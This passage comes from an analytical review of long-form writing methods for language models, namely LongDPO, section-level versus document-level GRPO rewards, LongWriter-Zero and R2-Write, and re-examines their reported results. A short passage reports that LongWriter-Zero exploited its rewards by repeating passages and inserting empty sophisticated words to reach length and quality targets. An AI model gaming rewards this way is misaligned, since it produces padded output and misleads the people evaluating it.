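Both methods start from the same two LongWriter models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, and use the same 2,500 WildChat requests and UltraFeedback pairs. Training runs for 250 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

For whole-response DPO, the model writes four complete responses to each request, and Ping and colleagues pair the highest-reward response with a random one of the other three. LongDPO takes its pairs from the tree search.

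LongDPO therefore differs from the baseline in several ways at once. It judges smaller units, selects better text to imitate, filters out contradictions and rewrites weak steps on the advice of a much larger model. It can also produce up to four pairs per request, while the baseline produces one. Ping and colleagues do not report how many pairs each method used or the value of $\beta$, so the baseline may not have had its best settings.

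### Results by requested length

Each cell gives the score with whole-response DPO, followed by the score with LongDPO.

| Words requested | Requests | Llama length | Llama quality | Qwen length | Qwen quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 17 | 90.93 → 90.68 | 85.78 → 86.27 | 86.32 → 88.93 | 88.23 → 91.91 |
| 500 to 2,000 | 20 | 76.67 → 77.23 | 85.46 → 91.25 | 88.71 → 85.47 | 89.16 → 91.25 |
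| 2,000 to 4,000 | 11 | 90.01 → 93.35 | 90.53 → 90.53 | 89.28 → 88.63 | 84.09 → 85.60 |
| 4,000 or more | 12 | 81.07 → 88.25 | 80.90 → 85.06 | 60.89 → 71.14 | 78.82 → 85.41 |
| Average of the four | 60 | 84.67 → 87.38 | 85.66 → 88.28 | 81.30 → 83.54 | 85.07 → 88.54 |

Ping and colleagues report an average length score of 85.55 for the Llama model with DPO, but their four scores average 84.67. The misprint understates LongDPO's lead as 1.83 points, when it is 2.71.

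The length gains are concentrated in the longest band. If every text in that band fell short by the same proportion, the scores would correspond to an increase from 73% to 81% of the requested length for the Llama model and from 56% to 63% for the Qwen model. On requests for 500 to 4,000 words, the Qwen model kept closer to the requested length with whole-response DPO. The averages give each band equal weight, so the 12 longest requests count as much as the 20 requests for 500 to 2,000 words. Weighting by the number of requests reduces the lead in length score to 2.2 points for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen.

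Quality improved more evenly, with LongDPO scoring higher in seven of the eight comparisons and tying in the other. This consistency is better evidence for the method than the result in any single band.

Comparisons with the models before preference training are less reliable. Ping and colleagues' eight scores for the Llama model before this training are identical to those in Bai and colleagues' paper, so they were probably copied from it. If so, the scores before and after training come from separate evaluations, possibly with different versions of GPT-4o as the judge.

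### What 12 requests can show

LongDPO's lead of 7.18 in length score for the Llama model amounts to 86 points over 12 texts. One text could account for all of it, if the model wrote less than a third of the requested length after DPO and close to the full length after LongDPO. The Qwen model's lead amounts to 123 points, so at least two texts must have improved. Such large swings are plausible because a model's output length can vary from one run to the next, which He and colleagues built a benchmark to measure. Ping and colleagues fixed the random seed, which makes the result repeatable but does not show how much it would change with another seed.

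The quality scores in this band rest on 72 marks, six for each text. The Llama model's gain of 4.16 equals 12 additional marks, as if one rating in six had gone up by a single mark. The gains by criterion were as follows:

| Criterion | Llama: DPO → LongDPO | Qwen: DPO → LongDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 93.75 → 93.75 | 85.41 → 91.67 |
| Accuracy | 83.33 → 85.42 | 81.25 → 91.67 |
| Coherence | 77.08 → 85.42 | 83.33 → 83.33 |
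| Clarity | 77.08 → 81.25 | 81.25 → 83.33 |
| Breadth and depth | 83.33 → 87.50 | 85.41 → 83.33 |
| Reading experience | 70.83 → 77.08 | 70.83 → 79.16 |

The Llama model gained most in coherence and the Qwen model in accuracy. Qwen's coherence did not change, and Llama's accuracy rose by only one mark across the 12 texts. Only reading experience improved substantially for both. If step-level feedback fixed one particular weakness in long texts, the two models' gains should be more similar.

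The table also shows an error in the main results. The six scores for the Qwen model with DPO average 81.25, but its printed quality score is 78.82. If the six scores are right, LongDPO's lead in quality for Qwen beyond 4,000 words is 4.2 points instead of 6.6.

To check the judge, Ping and colleagues ran the evaluation three times, and average quality varied by about 0.5. Variation from the judge would be roughly twice as large for 12 requests as for the whole set, which is still smaller than the gains. But all three runs evaluated the same trained models, so the figure leaves out variation between training runs. The same table lists LongDPO at 88.2 for English requests and the untrained Llama model at 82.2, but the 82.2 is Bai and colleagues' score for English and Chinese together, so the 6-point difference is not a like-for-like comparison. The untrained model scored 85.1 on English requests.

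### LongGenBench results

The next table gives the completion rate and STIC-2 at both lengths. The "LongDPO data, DPO loss" column comes from an ablation in which Ping and colleagues trained on LongDPO's data without the stepwise loss.

| Model and length | Measure | Before | DPO | LongDPO data, DPO loss | LongDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 16,000 tokens | Completion | 46.00 | 64.99 | 67.89 | 69.38 |
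| | STIC-2 | 9.80 | 16.29 | 17.29 | 18.45 |
| Llama, 32,000 tokens | Completion | 34.50 | 65.24 | 67.79 | 68.35 |
| | STIC-2 | 10.00 | 20.39 | 21.67 | 22.15 |
| Qwen, 16,000 tokens | Completion | 98.94 | 95.95 | 97.42 | 98.51 |
| | STIC-2 | 31.02 | 29.83 | 31.44 | 32.52 |
| Qwen, 32,000 tokens | Completion | 58.67 | 82.23 | 83.78 | 84.95 |
| | STIC-2 | 18.93 | 22.33 | 24.32 − 1.08 = 23.24 | 24.32 |

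Whole-response DPO delivers most of LongDPO's improvement for the Llama model. It raises the completion rate by 19 points at 16,000 tokens and 31 points at 32,000, compared with 23 and 34 for LongDPO. This seems to contradict Ping and colleagues' statement that DPO alone brought no substantial improvement.

At 32,000 tokens, LongDPO barely changed the Llama model's STIC-1, which went from 33.60 to 33.69. The model still follows about a third of the instructions for the parts it writes, but it writes twice as many parts. The Qwen model's STIC-1 at this length fell from 33.58 to 29.86, and its STIC-2 rose only because its completion rate did.

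These texts are much longer than the 8,192 tokens where LongDPO's trees stop, so what the models learned carries over to longer outputs. Ping and colleagues illustrate this with a diary whose writer has to visit a farmers' market every five weeks, starting in week 10. Before LongDPO training, the Llama model includes the week 10 visit but sends the writer to a botanical garden in week 15. After training, it includes both visits.

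### General abilities

Preference training on long texts could damage other skills, so Ping and colleagues also tested the models on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and GSM8K. With LongDPO, the Llama model improved on every test, rising from 57.7% to 61.3% on GSM8K. The Qwen model's largest drop was 0.4 points, on one of the two TruthfulQA scores.

Ping and colleagues report that the Qwen model's MMLU score fell from 74.16% to 63.67% with whole-response DPO, and they highlight this as a sign of the harm DPO can do. A copying error seems at least as likely as a loss of 10 points, because 63.67 is also the Llama model's MMLU score with LongDPO in the same table, and the Qwen model's GSM8K score did not fall. The Qwen model's TruthfulQA scores did fall with DPO, by 6.0 and 4.1 points, so some damage may be real.

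### Human preferences

Three students with experience in language processing compared texts from the models before and after LongDPO.

| | Diversity | Consistency | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongDPO better | 65.0% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Tie | 8.3% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| LongDPO worse | 26.7% | 21.6% | 31.6% |

The percentages are consistent with 60 comparisons per criterion, enough that chance is an unlikely explanation for the students' preferences. However, the students did not compare LongDPO with whole-response DPO, so their preferences are evidence for the training as a whole but don't show whether the use of steps contributed.

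Pairs of annotators agreed 58% to 65% of the time, which Ping and colleagues call a high level of consistency. The agreement is modest, since two people choosing at random, with verdicts in the same proportions, would agree about 48% of the time. The agreement table also gives different figures for the same two people depending on the order in which it lists them, such as 61.7% and 58.4%, although the order should not affect how often they agree.

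### What the critiques contribute

To isolate the effect of the critiques, Ping and colleagues trained one version on pairs from the tree search without rewriting any steps. In another, the model wrote its own critiques in place of the 70-billion-parameter judge. The scores below are averages over the four length bands, and those with critiques are also averaged over three thresholds for rewriting.

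| Training | Llama length | Llama quality | Qwen length | Qwen quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response DPO | 84.67 | 85.66 | 81.30 | 85.07 |
| Tree search, no critiques | 85.45 | 86.27 | 81.77 | 85.12 |
| Tree search, model's own critiques | 85.17 | 86.96 | 81.73 | 87.20 |
| Tree search, judge's critiques | 87.14 | 88.22 | 83.03 | 88.40 |

Without critiques, LongDPO leads whole-response DPO by 0.8 points on length and 0.6 on quality for Llama, and by 0.5 on length and 0.05 on quality for Qwen. This small lead is the combined effect of judging steps, selecting better steps, checking for contradictions and using the stepwise loss. The judge's critiques account for about 70% of the full method's lead in length and between 76% and 98% of its lead in quality.

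In theory, choosing the best of four candidates at every step should have given a larger lead. The judge's ratings of blocks may be too noisy to show the advantage, or most of the WildChat requests may have needed only one or two blocks. In the longest band, though, the search without critiques raised the length score by about 3 points for both models, while quality fell by 1.4 for Llama and rose by 1.4 for Qwen.

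The model's own critiques did not improve length but raised quality by 0.7 points for Llama and 2.1 for Qwen. For Qwen, that is nearly two-thirds of the gain from the judge's critiques. So the benefit comes partly from rewriting weak text and partly from a stronger model's advice.

Neither benefit depends on steps, since developers could rewrite complete responses in the same way. Ping and colleagues did not test whole-response DPO on rewritten responses, so their experiments cannot show that step-level training beats whole-response training when the text is equally good.

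### Sensitivity to the rewriting threshold

The main results use a rewriting threshold of 2.5, but Ping and colleagues also tried 2.0, which rewrites fewer steps, and 3.0, which rewrites more. The scores for requests of 4,000 words or more were:

| Threshold | Llama length | Llama quality | Qwen length | Qwen quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88.86 | 80.20 | 66.85 | 82.59 |
| 2.5 | 88.25 | 85.06 | 71.14 | 85.41 |
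| 3.0 | 86.19 | 80.55 | 64.99 | 81.51 |
| Average | 87.77 | 81.94 | 67.66 | 83.17 |
| Whole-response DPO | 81.07 | 80.90 | 60.89 | 78.82 |

The threshold used in the main results, 2.5, gives the best score in three of the four columns. At the other two thresholds, the Llama model's quality is slightly below that of whole-response DPO. Ping and colleagues do not explain how they chose 2.5. If they chose it after seeing these scores, the main results are too favourable.

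The averages are a safer guide. LongDPO's average lead over whole-response DPO in length is 6.7 points for Llama and 6.8 for Qwen, and its lead in quality is 1.0 and 4.3 points respectively. The length gain looks fairly solid, unlike Llama's quality gain, since it appears at every threshold for both models, although all six results depend on the same 12 requests.

The Llama model's average quality score across all four bands was 86.27 with no rewriting, 89.57 with a rewriting threshold of 2.0, 88.28 at 2.5 and 86.80 at 3.0. Rewriting only the worst steps may be best, because a rewrite can make an acceptable step worse. But the Qwen model's quality barely changed between thresholds, so the pattern could be noise.

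### The stepwise loss on the same data

In the LongGenBench table, LongDPO beats ordinary DPO on the same data for both models, at both lengths and on all three measures, including STIC-1. The 12 gains range from 0.5 to 2.2 points, but they are not independent, because STIC-2 largely follows from the other two measures.

LongDPO's better data contributed at least as much as its loss to the improvement in completion rate over the DPO baseline. Training on that data with the ordinary loss produced between 57% and 82% of the improvement.

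It is also unclear what the ordinary loss was applied to. Ping and colleagues say that both runs used the same training data, but a tree produces pairs of steps, not pairs of complete responses. If they compared texts made by attaching each step to its prefix, the two losses are identical, as the previous section showed, and the differences in results are noise. If they joined a tree's rejected steps end to end, the rejected text would be incoherent, because each rejected step continues the chosen text, not the rejected step before it. The model could then lower its loss by recognising the breaks, without learning much about good writing.

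Ping and colleagues' LongDPO scores for the Llama model at 32,000 tokens changed between the preprint and the published paper, which gives some idea of the noise. The completion rate rose from 66.96 to 68.35 and STIC-2 from 20.83 to 22.15, while the scores for the untrained model and for DPO stayed the same. The published paper reports 67.79 and 21.67 for training without the stepwise loss. Both are higher than the preprint's LongDPO scores, so the unexplained revision is larger than the effect of the loss at this length.

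### The memory pool

Ping and colleagues tested the memory pool on LLM-AggreFact, a set of tasks in which a model decides whether a document supports a claim. The Qwen model's balanced accuracy averaged 72.92% before training, 72.30% after LongDPO without the memory pool and 73.67% with it. The version with the pool did better on 9 of the 11 tasks.

The gain of 1.4 points is small, and the test measures a different skill from the one the pool is meant to improve. A model can become better at checking claims against documents and still write a bus report that lists 60 buses in one part and 80 in another. Ping and colleagues did not test for this directly by counting contradictions in long texts written by models trained with and without the pool.

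### Why length improved without a reward for length

LongDPO's judge did not take the requested length into account, yet the models' responses matched it more closely after training. Some of this improvement is a general effect of preference training, since whole-response DPO also raised the average length score, by 1.5 points for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen.

The judge's criteria could explain part of the rest, because they favour candidates that cover more of the request and so teach the model to keep writing. This fits the Qwen model, whose low scores beyond 4,000 words probably reflect texts that stopped too early. It fits the Llama model less well. Bai and colleagues found that, on the longest requests in both languages, it wrote 7,630 words on average when the requested length averaged 8,000, so some of its texts were probably too long and others too short.

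Training may also have made repetitive loops and early stops rarer. Loops make a text too long, early stops make it too short, and a judge of quality should score both lower. Reducing these failures would improve the length score even if the model learned nothing about word counts.

The critiques are another possible explanation, because advice to add detail should lead to longer steps. But the model's own critiques presumably included such advice too, and they did not change the length score.

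Longer responses are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they should have lowered the scores on short requests. On requests for under 500 words, the length score was only 0.25 lower than with DPO for Llama, and it was 2.6 higher for Qwen. Ping and colleagues don't report word counts, which would show whether the trained models write more or just vary less in length.

Preference training did not create the ability to write at length. Ping and colleagues applied LongDPO to Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model that had apparently not been trained on LongWriter's long examples. On requests for more than 4,000 words, its length score was 19.57 before training, 18.33 with DPO and 21.50 with LongDPO, although quality rose from 82.35 to 86.04. On requests for 2,000 to 4,000 words, LongDPO raised the length score from 71.38 to 78.79. Supervised fine-tuning has a far larger effect. Bai and colleagues'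 9-billion-parameter model scored 0 for length beyond 4,000 words without the long examples and 80.3 with them. A search can only choose among texts that the model already writes, so it cannot find longer ones if the model always stops early.

### LongWriter's result with whole-response DPO

Ping and colleagues describe their weak DPO baseline as consistent with the results of Bai and colleagues, who reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *LongWriter*, they state that DPO significantly improved both length and quality. These are the scores of their 9-billion-parameter model before and after whole-response DPO:

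| Requests | Length | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| All, both languages | 78.6 → 82.6 | 82.3 → 85.4 |
| All, English | 83.0 → 85.7 | 83.5 → 83.1 |
| 4,000 words or more, both languages | 80.3 → 90.3 | 77.3 → 81.6 |
| 4,000 words or more, English | 89.6 → 93.0 | 77.4 → 75.7 |

Quality did not improve on the English requests, which are the ones LongDPO uses, so Ping and colleagues are right about those requests. Since each language has 60 requests, the quality score on the Chinese requests must have risen by about 6.6 points. The length score improved in both languages. Human annotators preferred the DPO-trained model to the original in 58% of comparisons.

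In the longest band, whole-response DPO raised the length score by 10 points and the quality score by 4.3 across both languages. These gains are about as large as LongDPO's, but they come from a different model and a different set of requests. One likely reason is that Bai and colleagues included the length score when they ranked the four responses, whereas Ping and colleagues chose by the judge's reward alone. A baseline that rewarded length directly might have matched or beaten LongDPO on length with little extra work, since a program can count words without a judge.

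Huang and colleagues found that reward models do markedly worse on long texts than on short ones, which would make whole-response labels less reliable. To the extent that less reliable labels weakened the DPO baseline, judging smaller pieces has a real advantage.

### Replications

No other team appears to have published a replication of LongDPO's comparison with DPO, although later papers on long-form writing, such as He and colleagues', cite the method. *LongWriter-Zero* reports LongBench-Write results for Bai and colleagues' DPO model but not for LongDPO. Its own 32-billion-parameter model, trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for complete texts, scored 84.2 for length and 88.4 for quality. LongDPO's averages are similar, but the models differ in size and the *LongWriter-Zero* scores cover both languages, so the comparison does not establish which kind of feedback works better.

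## Segment rewards and document rewards in reinforcement learning

Ping and colleagues compared LongDPO with whole-response DPO, but the two methods differed in their training texts as well as in how much text the judge rated at once. Xu and colleagues came closer to varying only the amount of text judged. They trained the same models with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, giving one reward per report in one condition and one per section in the other.

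### Group relative policy optimisation

The algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ texts, and a judge scores them. The advantage of text $i$ is the distance of its score $r_i$ from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes texts with positive advantages more likely and texts with negative advantages less likely. The algorithm limits how much one update can change a text's probability, and a KL penalty can keep the model close to the reference model. The updated model then writes new texts for the next round of training, whereas LongDPO collects its pairs only once.

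Suppose eight texts score 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.4, 3.6, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0. The average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the best text has an advantage of +1.67 and the worst −1.67. If the scores were a tenth as far apart, the advantages would be the same. So when all the texts in a group are about equally good, noise in the judge's scores affects training as much as a real difference would.

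*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that when each text gets one reward, every token in it gets the same advantage. Whole-response DPO has the same limitation.

### One reward per report or one per section

For the document reward, the model writes eight complete reports from the same request and outline, and the judge gives each report a single score. For segment rewards, the model writes eight versions of one section from the same request, outline and earlier sections, and GRPO compares these versions only with one another.

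As in a stepwise preference pair, the shared prefix rules out earlier parts of the text as the cause of a difference in score. If eight versions of part five of the bus report follow the same four parts, differences in their scores cannot come from those four parts. If the versions came from eight separate reports, one might score higher only because its part two had supplied better figures. The shared prefix also corrects for difficulty. A judge may be stricter about recommendations than about summaries, but this lowers the group's average along with each score and leaves the advantages unchanged. GRPO uses all eight scores and the distances between them, whereas DPO uses only which of two candidates is better.

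Xu and colleagues divided 1,378 reports on 80 subjects into 6,163 section-level training examples. They left out DPO to keep the optimiser fixed, so the experiment does not compare segment rewards in GRPO with LongDPO.

The two conditions still differ in more than the size of the judged unit. The document reward prompt uses different criteria from the section prompt and seems poorly suited to its purpose, since it describes the text as a section of a report and includes only a shortened version of the request. Xu and colleagues also list a maximum sequence length of 4,096 tokens for segment training. The average report has about 6,400 tokens, so if they used the same limit for document training, it would have cut many reports short.

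### Benchmark results

The table gives overall scores out of 100 on DeepResearch Bench. In the "best of eight" row, the untrained model writes eight candidates and the judge picks one.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.49 | 35.85 | 26.09 |
| No training, best of eight | 34.80 | 35.92 | 26.85 |
| Document reward | 33.42 | 36.03 | 27.60 |
| Segment reward, one overall score | 34.55 | 36.48 | 29.55 |
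| Segment reward, three criteria | 35.61 | 38.84 | 31.16 |

Segment rewards with all three criteria beat the document reward by 2.19, 2.81 and 3.56 points. But the document reward is a weak baseline. It improved Qwen3-32B by only 0.18 points, and for Qwen3-8B it did worse than picking the best of eight texts without training.

The fairest test of granularity compares a document reward and a segment reward that both use a single overall score. The segment reward still does better for all three models, by 1.13, 0.45 and 1.95 points. Judging sections separately therefore accounts for about half of the full method's lead on the two smaller models and 16% on Qwen3-32B. The rest comes from replacing the overall score with separate scores for adherence, coherence and relevance.

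Removing one criterion at a time also shows how much the criteria matter. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

| Segment reward | DeepResearch Bench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| All three criteria | 38.84 | 72.7 |
| Without adherence | 36.36 | 67.6 |
| Without coherence | 36.04 | 68.5 |
| Without relevance | 35.03 | 66.8 |

Removing any one criterion from the segment rewards eliminates nearly all of their lead over the document reward, which scores 36.03 on DeepResearch Bench. Without the relevance criterion, the trained model scores below the untrained one. All three incomplete versions also do worse than training with a single overall score per section. Judging sections separately can therefore bring little or no benefit if the judge ignores part of what makes a section good.

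Xu and colleagues argue that using the same judge for training and evaluation affects every condition equally. This is true only if a model learns the judge's preferences equally well from both kinds of training, and it may well learn them faster from section-level feedback. Even the smaller lead of 1.19 points for Qwen3-8B under the Qwen judge may be too high. The overall score combines completeness, insight, instruction following and readability, but under the Qwen judge these four scores rose by only 0.21 to 0.62 points, so no average of them could have risen by more than 0.62.

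All the models also receive an outline and the same set of source documents at test time, so the experiment measures how well they write sections, not how well they plan a report or find material. A good outline probably makes local rewards look safer than they would be without one. If the outline assigns diesel exhaust to part six, the model is less likely to cover the subject fully in part three.

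### Human rankings

Three annotators ranked reports from the untrained model, the model trained with document rewards and the model trained with segment rewards for all 100 DeepResearch Bench questions, without knowing which model wrote which report. The published mean ranks are 1.84 for segment rewards, 2.41 for document rewards and 2.72 for the untrained model, where lower is better.

These three mean ranks cannot all be correct. Each annotator gives the ranks 1, 2 and 3 to every set of reports, so the means must add to 6, but they add to 6.97. Xu and colleagues also report how often each model beat the others. Segment training beat document training in 56% of comparisons and the untrained model in 60%, while document training beat the untrained model in 56%. Those win rates imply mean ranks of 1.84 for segment training, 2.00 for document training and 2.16 for the untrained model. The gap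 between segment and document training is then 0.16 instead of 0.57.

A win rate of 56% over 300 rankings is some evidence that people prefer the reports from segment training. It is weaker evidence than 300 independent rankings would give, because the rankings cover only 100 questions and annotators who read the same three reports tend to agree.

### Stability and cost

Training with document rewards was unstable, and without a KL penalty it collapsed at about step 80. With the penalty, its quality score on held-out requests levelled off at about 3.3, while training with segment rewards reached about 4.3. The gradient norm stayed near 1.0 with segment rewards but jumped above 3.0 with document rewards.

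For Qwen3-8B, a step of segment training took 52.8 seconds, compared with 45.2 for document training. Segment training reached the target performance in 300 steps (4.4 hours), while document training was still unstable after 450 steps (more than 5.6 hours). Since each segment example contains only one section, Xu and colleagues equate those 300 steps with about 69 steps on complete reports.

Xu and colleagues also estimate that each step of segment training uses 1.75 times as many tokens as a step of document training. But their figure for document training, about 970 tokens, includes only the request and the section titles, not the 6,400-token report the model must write. With the report included, document training would use more tokens per step than segment training, so the estimate understates the saving from segment rewards.

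### Adding up the section scores

Xu and colleagues tested a reward between the two extremes. The judge scores each section on the three criteria, but the update for every section uses the total for the report. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Reward | DeepResearch Bench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the document | 33.42 | 63.7 |
| Sum of the section scores | 34.16 | 68.8 |
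| Each section's own score | 35.61 | 70.6 |

The first two rows differ in the judge's criteria and in how much text it reads at once, but both give every section the same reward. These changes to the judging produce a third of the total gain on DeepResearch Bench and three-quarters on WritingBench. The last two rows use the same judge and criteria but assign credit differently. The differences between their scores, 1.45 and 1.8 points, are therefore the best available estimates of how much local credit adds.

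The gain from summed scores on DeepResearch Bench is uncertain. Insight and readability improved, but completeness fell by 0.8 points and instruction following by 2.7, and an unweighted average of the four scores would have fallen slightly.

Xu and colleagues intended this control to show that document rewards have a problem other than noise. They say they increased the group size "to match the number of segments per document", and conclude that noise cannot explain the remaining gap. The adjustment is hard to interpret because their reports have three to six sections and their normal group size is already eight.

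The conclusion also depends on how the sections were sampled. In the main method, the model always continues from reference text. If the control worked the same way, a candidate for section two could not affect the score of section five. The other sections' scores would then only add noise to the update for section two, and that noise would average out with enough samples. The summed reward would push the model in the same direction as the local reward, so the gap between the two would come from noise, which the control was meant to rule out.

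If the sections did follow one another in a single text, the total would also include each section's real effect on later ones. The result would then suggest that reducing noise helped more than keeping those effects. *SD-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write about images in several parts, uses a similar control for independent parts, comparing separate advantages for each part with the average reward over all of them.

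### Whole-text rewards in LongWriter-Zero

*LongWriter-Zero* is the strongest case for outcome supervision. It used GRPO, without rewards for individual sections, to train Qwen2.5-32B, a base model not yet trained to follow instructions. A second model selected training requests from real chatbot conversations, keeping those that called for long, high-quality writing. Each response could be up to 14,000 tokens long.

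The reward has three parts. For length, a language model estimates a suitable range of words for each request. If a text has $\ell$ words and the range runs from $L_{\text{lower}}$ to $L_{\text{upper}}$, its length reward is

$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L_{\text{lower}} \le \ell \le L_{\text{upper}} \\ \ell / L_{\text{lower}} & \text{if } \ell < L_{\text{lower}} \\ (L_{\max} - \ell)/(L_{\max} - L_{\text{upper}}) & \text{if } \ell > L_{\text{upper}} \end{cases}$$

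where $L_{\max}$ is an upper limit. For a 4,000-word bus report the range would be 3,600 to 4,400 words, and a report of 3,000 words would earn 0.83. For quality, a reward model with 72 billion parameters predicts human preferences between texts. For format, a third reward checks the structure of the response and penalises repetition, because a model can otherwise reach the requested length by writing the same paragraph several times.

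The three rewards have different scales, so adding them directly could let one dominate. The method instead computes a separate advantage for each reward within the group and averages the three:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(A_{\text{length}} + A_{\text{write}} + A_{\text{format}}\right)$$

Every token still gets the same advantage, but that advantage reflects more information than a single overall score does. Length is also best judged on the whole text, because no single section can meet or miss a 4,000-word target.

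### Planning before writing

*LongWriter-Zero* also tests whether the model should think before it writes. One version prompts the model for the finished text immediately. Another prompts it to plan the structure, consider the audience and review its ideas first. A third version adds further pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, before reinforcement learning.

The team compared these versions against supervised fine-tuning on long examples, using WritingBench and Arena-Write. WritingBench scores run from 1 to 10. Arena-Write has 100 requests, on which a judge compares each model with six others to produce an Elo rating.

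| Training | WritingBench | Arena-Write Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.08 | 964 |
| Reinforcement learning, no planning | 8.04 | 668 |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.12 | 1,221 |
| Planning and further pretraining | 8.69 | 1,447 |

Without planning, reinforcement learning did worse than supervised fine-tuning on both measures. Planning raised the Elo rating by 553 points, which implies that the version with planning would win about 96% of direct comparisons with the version without it, but it raised the WritingBench score by only 0.08. Further pretraining had the opposite pattern, with the larger effect on WritingBench. It barely helped supervised fine-tuning, whose Elo rating rose from 964 to 971.

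The team built the quality reward from Qwen2.5-72B, which is also the Arena-Write judge, so the reward and the judge may have similar biases. However, the final model also beat each of six strong competitors when GPT-4.1 was the judge, with win rates from 62% to 98%. Human annotators also preferred it to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, though they declared more ties. A 14-billion-parameter version scored 8.49 on WritingBench, compared with 7.60 for the standard instruction-tuned model of that size.

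None of the three rewards rates the quality of the plan, but outcome supervision can still teach useful planning, because a good plan tends to lead to a better text and so becomes more likely. SuperWriter's tree credits plans in the same way, but with GRPO the effect emerges gradually over many updates. The plans in LongWriter-Zero grew longer during training, then levelled off in length, apparently once more planning no longer improved the text.

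These results also qualify the finding that document rewards are unstable. LongWriter-Zero trained for 150 steps without a KL penalty, and its scores kept rising, while Xu and colleagues' training with document rewards collapsed at about step 80. The two projects used different models, rewards and batch sizes, so the collapse may be due more to Xu and colleagues' setup than to a general weakness of outcome rewards.

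The model learned to exploit its rewards. It began stories with stock openings such as "Early morning", inserted sophisticated-sounding words where they added nothing, and repeated passages with slight changes to reach the required length. Stronger checks for repetition reduced these problems but did not eliminate them. The quality reward also does not include a detailed fact check, so the model could invent a battery price without lowering its score.

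### Better rewards for whole texts

Replacing a vague document reward with detailed section scores makes the feedback more detailed and also applies it to sections instead of the whole text. Several experiments show that more detailed feedback, or a better form of comparison, can bring large gains even when the judge still rates complete texts.

*R2-Write* compared two outcome rewards for training Qwen3-8B, which scored 71.84 on WritingBench before training. In one, the judge scores each text on its own. In the other, the judge rates the text as better than, equal to or worse than a high-quality reference. With GRPO, the model reached 75.20 using separate scores and 77.87 using comparisons. With PPO, it reached 73.42 and 78.42. The comparison reward therefore led by 2.7 points with GRPO and 5.0 with PPO. Xu and colleagues used the weaker kind of document reward, a score without a reference.

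The same comparison-based reward raised Qwen3-8B's score on DeepResearch Bench from 40.52 to 44.97, a gain of 4.45 points. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the model gained 3.93 points from the document reward and 6.12 from segment rewards. The two experiments used different judges and source documents, so the gains are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a better document reward could have narrowed the gap with segment rewards.

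Detailed criteria can help too. Zhao and colleagues compared Writer-R1's criteria, which a language model proposes, merges and then describes level by level, with criteria that it writes in a single call. The results for their 4-billion-parameter model on WritingBench were:

| Criteria | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.725 | |
| Written in one call | 0.719 | 0.766 |
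| Proposed, merged and described | 0.816 | 0.863 |

Better criteria added 0.097 both before and after reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning added 0.047 with either set of criteria. The whole advantage of the better criteria therefore came from using them to select examples for imitation and from showing them to the model before it wrote. The table is strong evidence for using clear criteria, but weaker evidence that they improve the reward itself.

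The 8-billion-parameter Writer-R1 scored 0.871, ahead of the 32-billion-parameter LongWriter-Zero at 0.802 and the 7-billion-parameter SuperWriter at 0.756. Four human experts also rated it above LongWriter-Zero, 0.741 to 0.684. On HelloBench, another set of writing tasks, its responses averaged 1,835 words, compared with 2,712 for LongWriter-Zero and 9,498 for SuperWriter. SuperWriter wrote about 9,000 words even when the task was to summarise.

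Other teams have adopted detailed whole-text rewards for similar reasons. *POLARIS* (2026) trains small models to write long stories using GRPO and a judge that follows a detailed scoring guide. It avoids a trained reward model partly because one can become outdated as the writing model's style changes. *DeepRubric* (2026) trains research agents with a reward based 50% on question-specific criteria, 20% on format, 20% on citations and 10% on the use of search tools.

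A fair test of segment rewards would need a document reward for which the judge applies the same detailed criteria to the whole report, compares it with a reference and gives one result. Xu and colleagues did not run that experiment. Their closest comparison, which uses summed section scores, shows that better judging explains part of the gain and that the remaining 1.45 to 1.8 points are attributable to local credit.

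### Rewards for reflection and revision

*R2-Write* supervises the writing process by rewarding how a model criticises and revises its draft before giving the final text, rather than by scoring sections. It starts by comparing models with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 20.9% to 67.3%, but its WritingBench score only from 71.2 to 71.8. When reasoning about writing, models mostly planned and seldom checked or corrected their work.

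To teach these habits, one model wrote a draft, another criticised it, and the first turned the criticism into its own reasoning and revised the draft. The pipeline kept only revisions that raised the score. Supervised fine-tuning used about 3,000 of these examples, and reinforcement learning used another 5,000 requests.

During reinforcement learning, a judge finds each passage in which the model identifies a problem and proposes a solution. It checks whether the problem is real, the solution meets the task's criteria and the final text implements it. The passage receives +1 if all three are true and −1 otherwise. For example, if the model writes that its bus report budgets for 80 buses instead of 60 and proposes correcting the figure, but the final report still says 80, the passage receives −1.

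The process reward $R_p$ is the average over all these passages. The answer reward $R_a$ is 1 if the final text beats the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The total is

$$R = \begin{cases} \alpha R_a + (1-\alpha) R_p & \text{if } R_a > 0 \\ R_a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The condition prevents the model from receiving a process reward for careful reflection that leads to a poor text. But with the published value of $\alpha = 0.25$, a text that beats the reference receives −0.5 if all its reflections are faulty, which is less than a losing text receives. *R2-Write* describes $\alpha$ as the weight of process supervision, so the formula may have the two weights reversed. Swapping them would change the winning text's reward to +0.5.

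These are the results for Qwen3-8B. "Reflection quality" is the score on a test that applies the same three questions as the process reward.

| Training | WritingBench | Reflection quality |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 80.71 | 0.586 |
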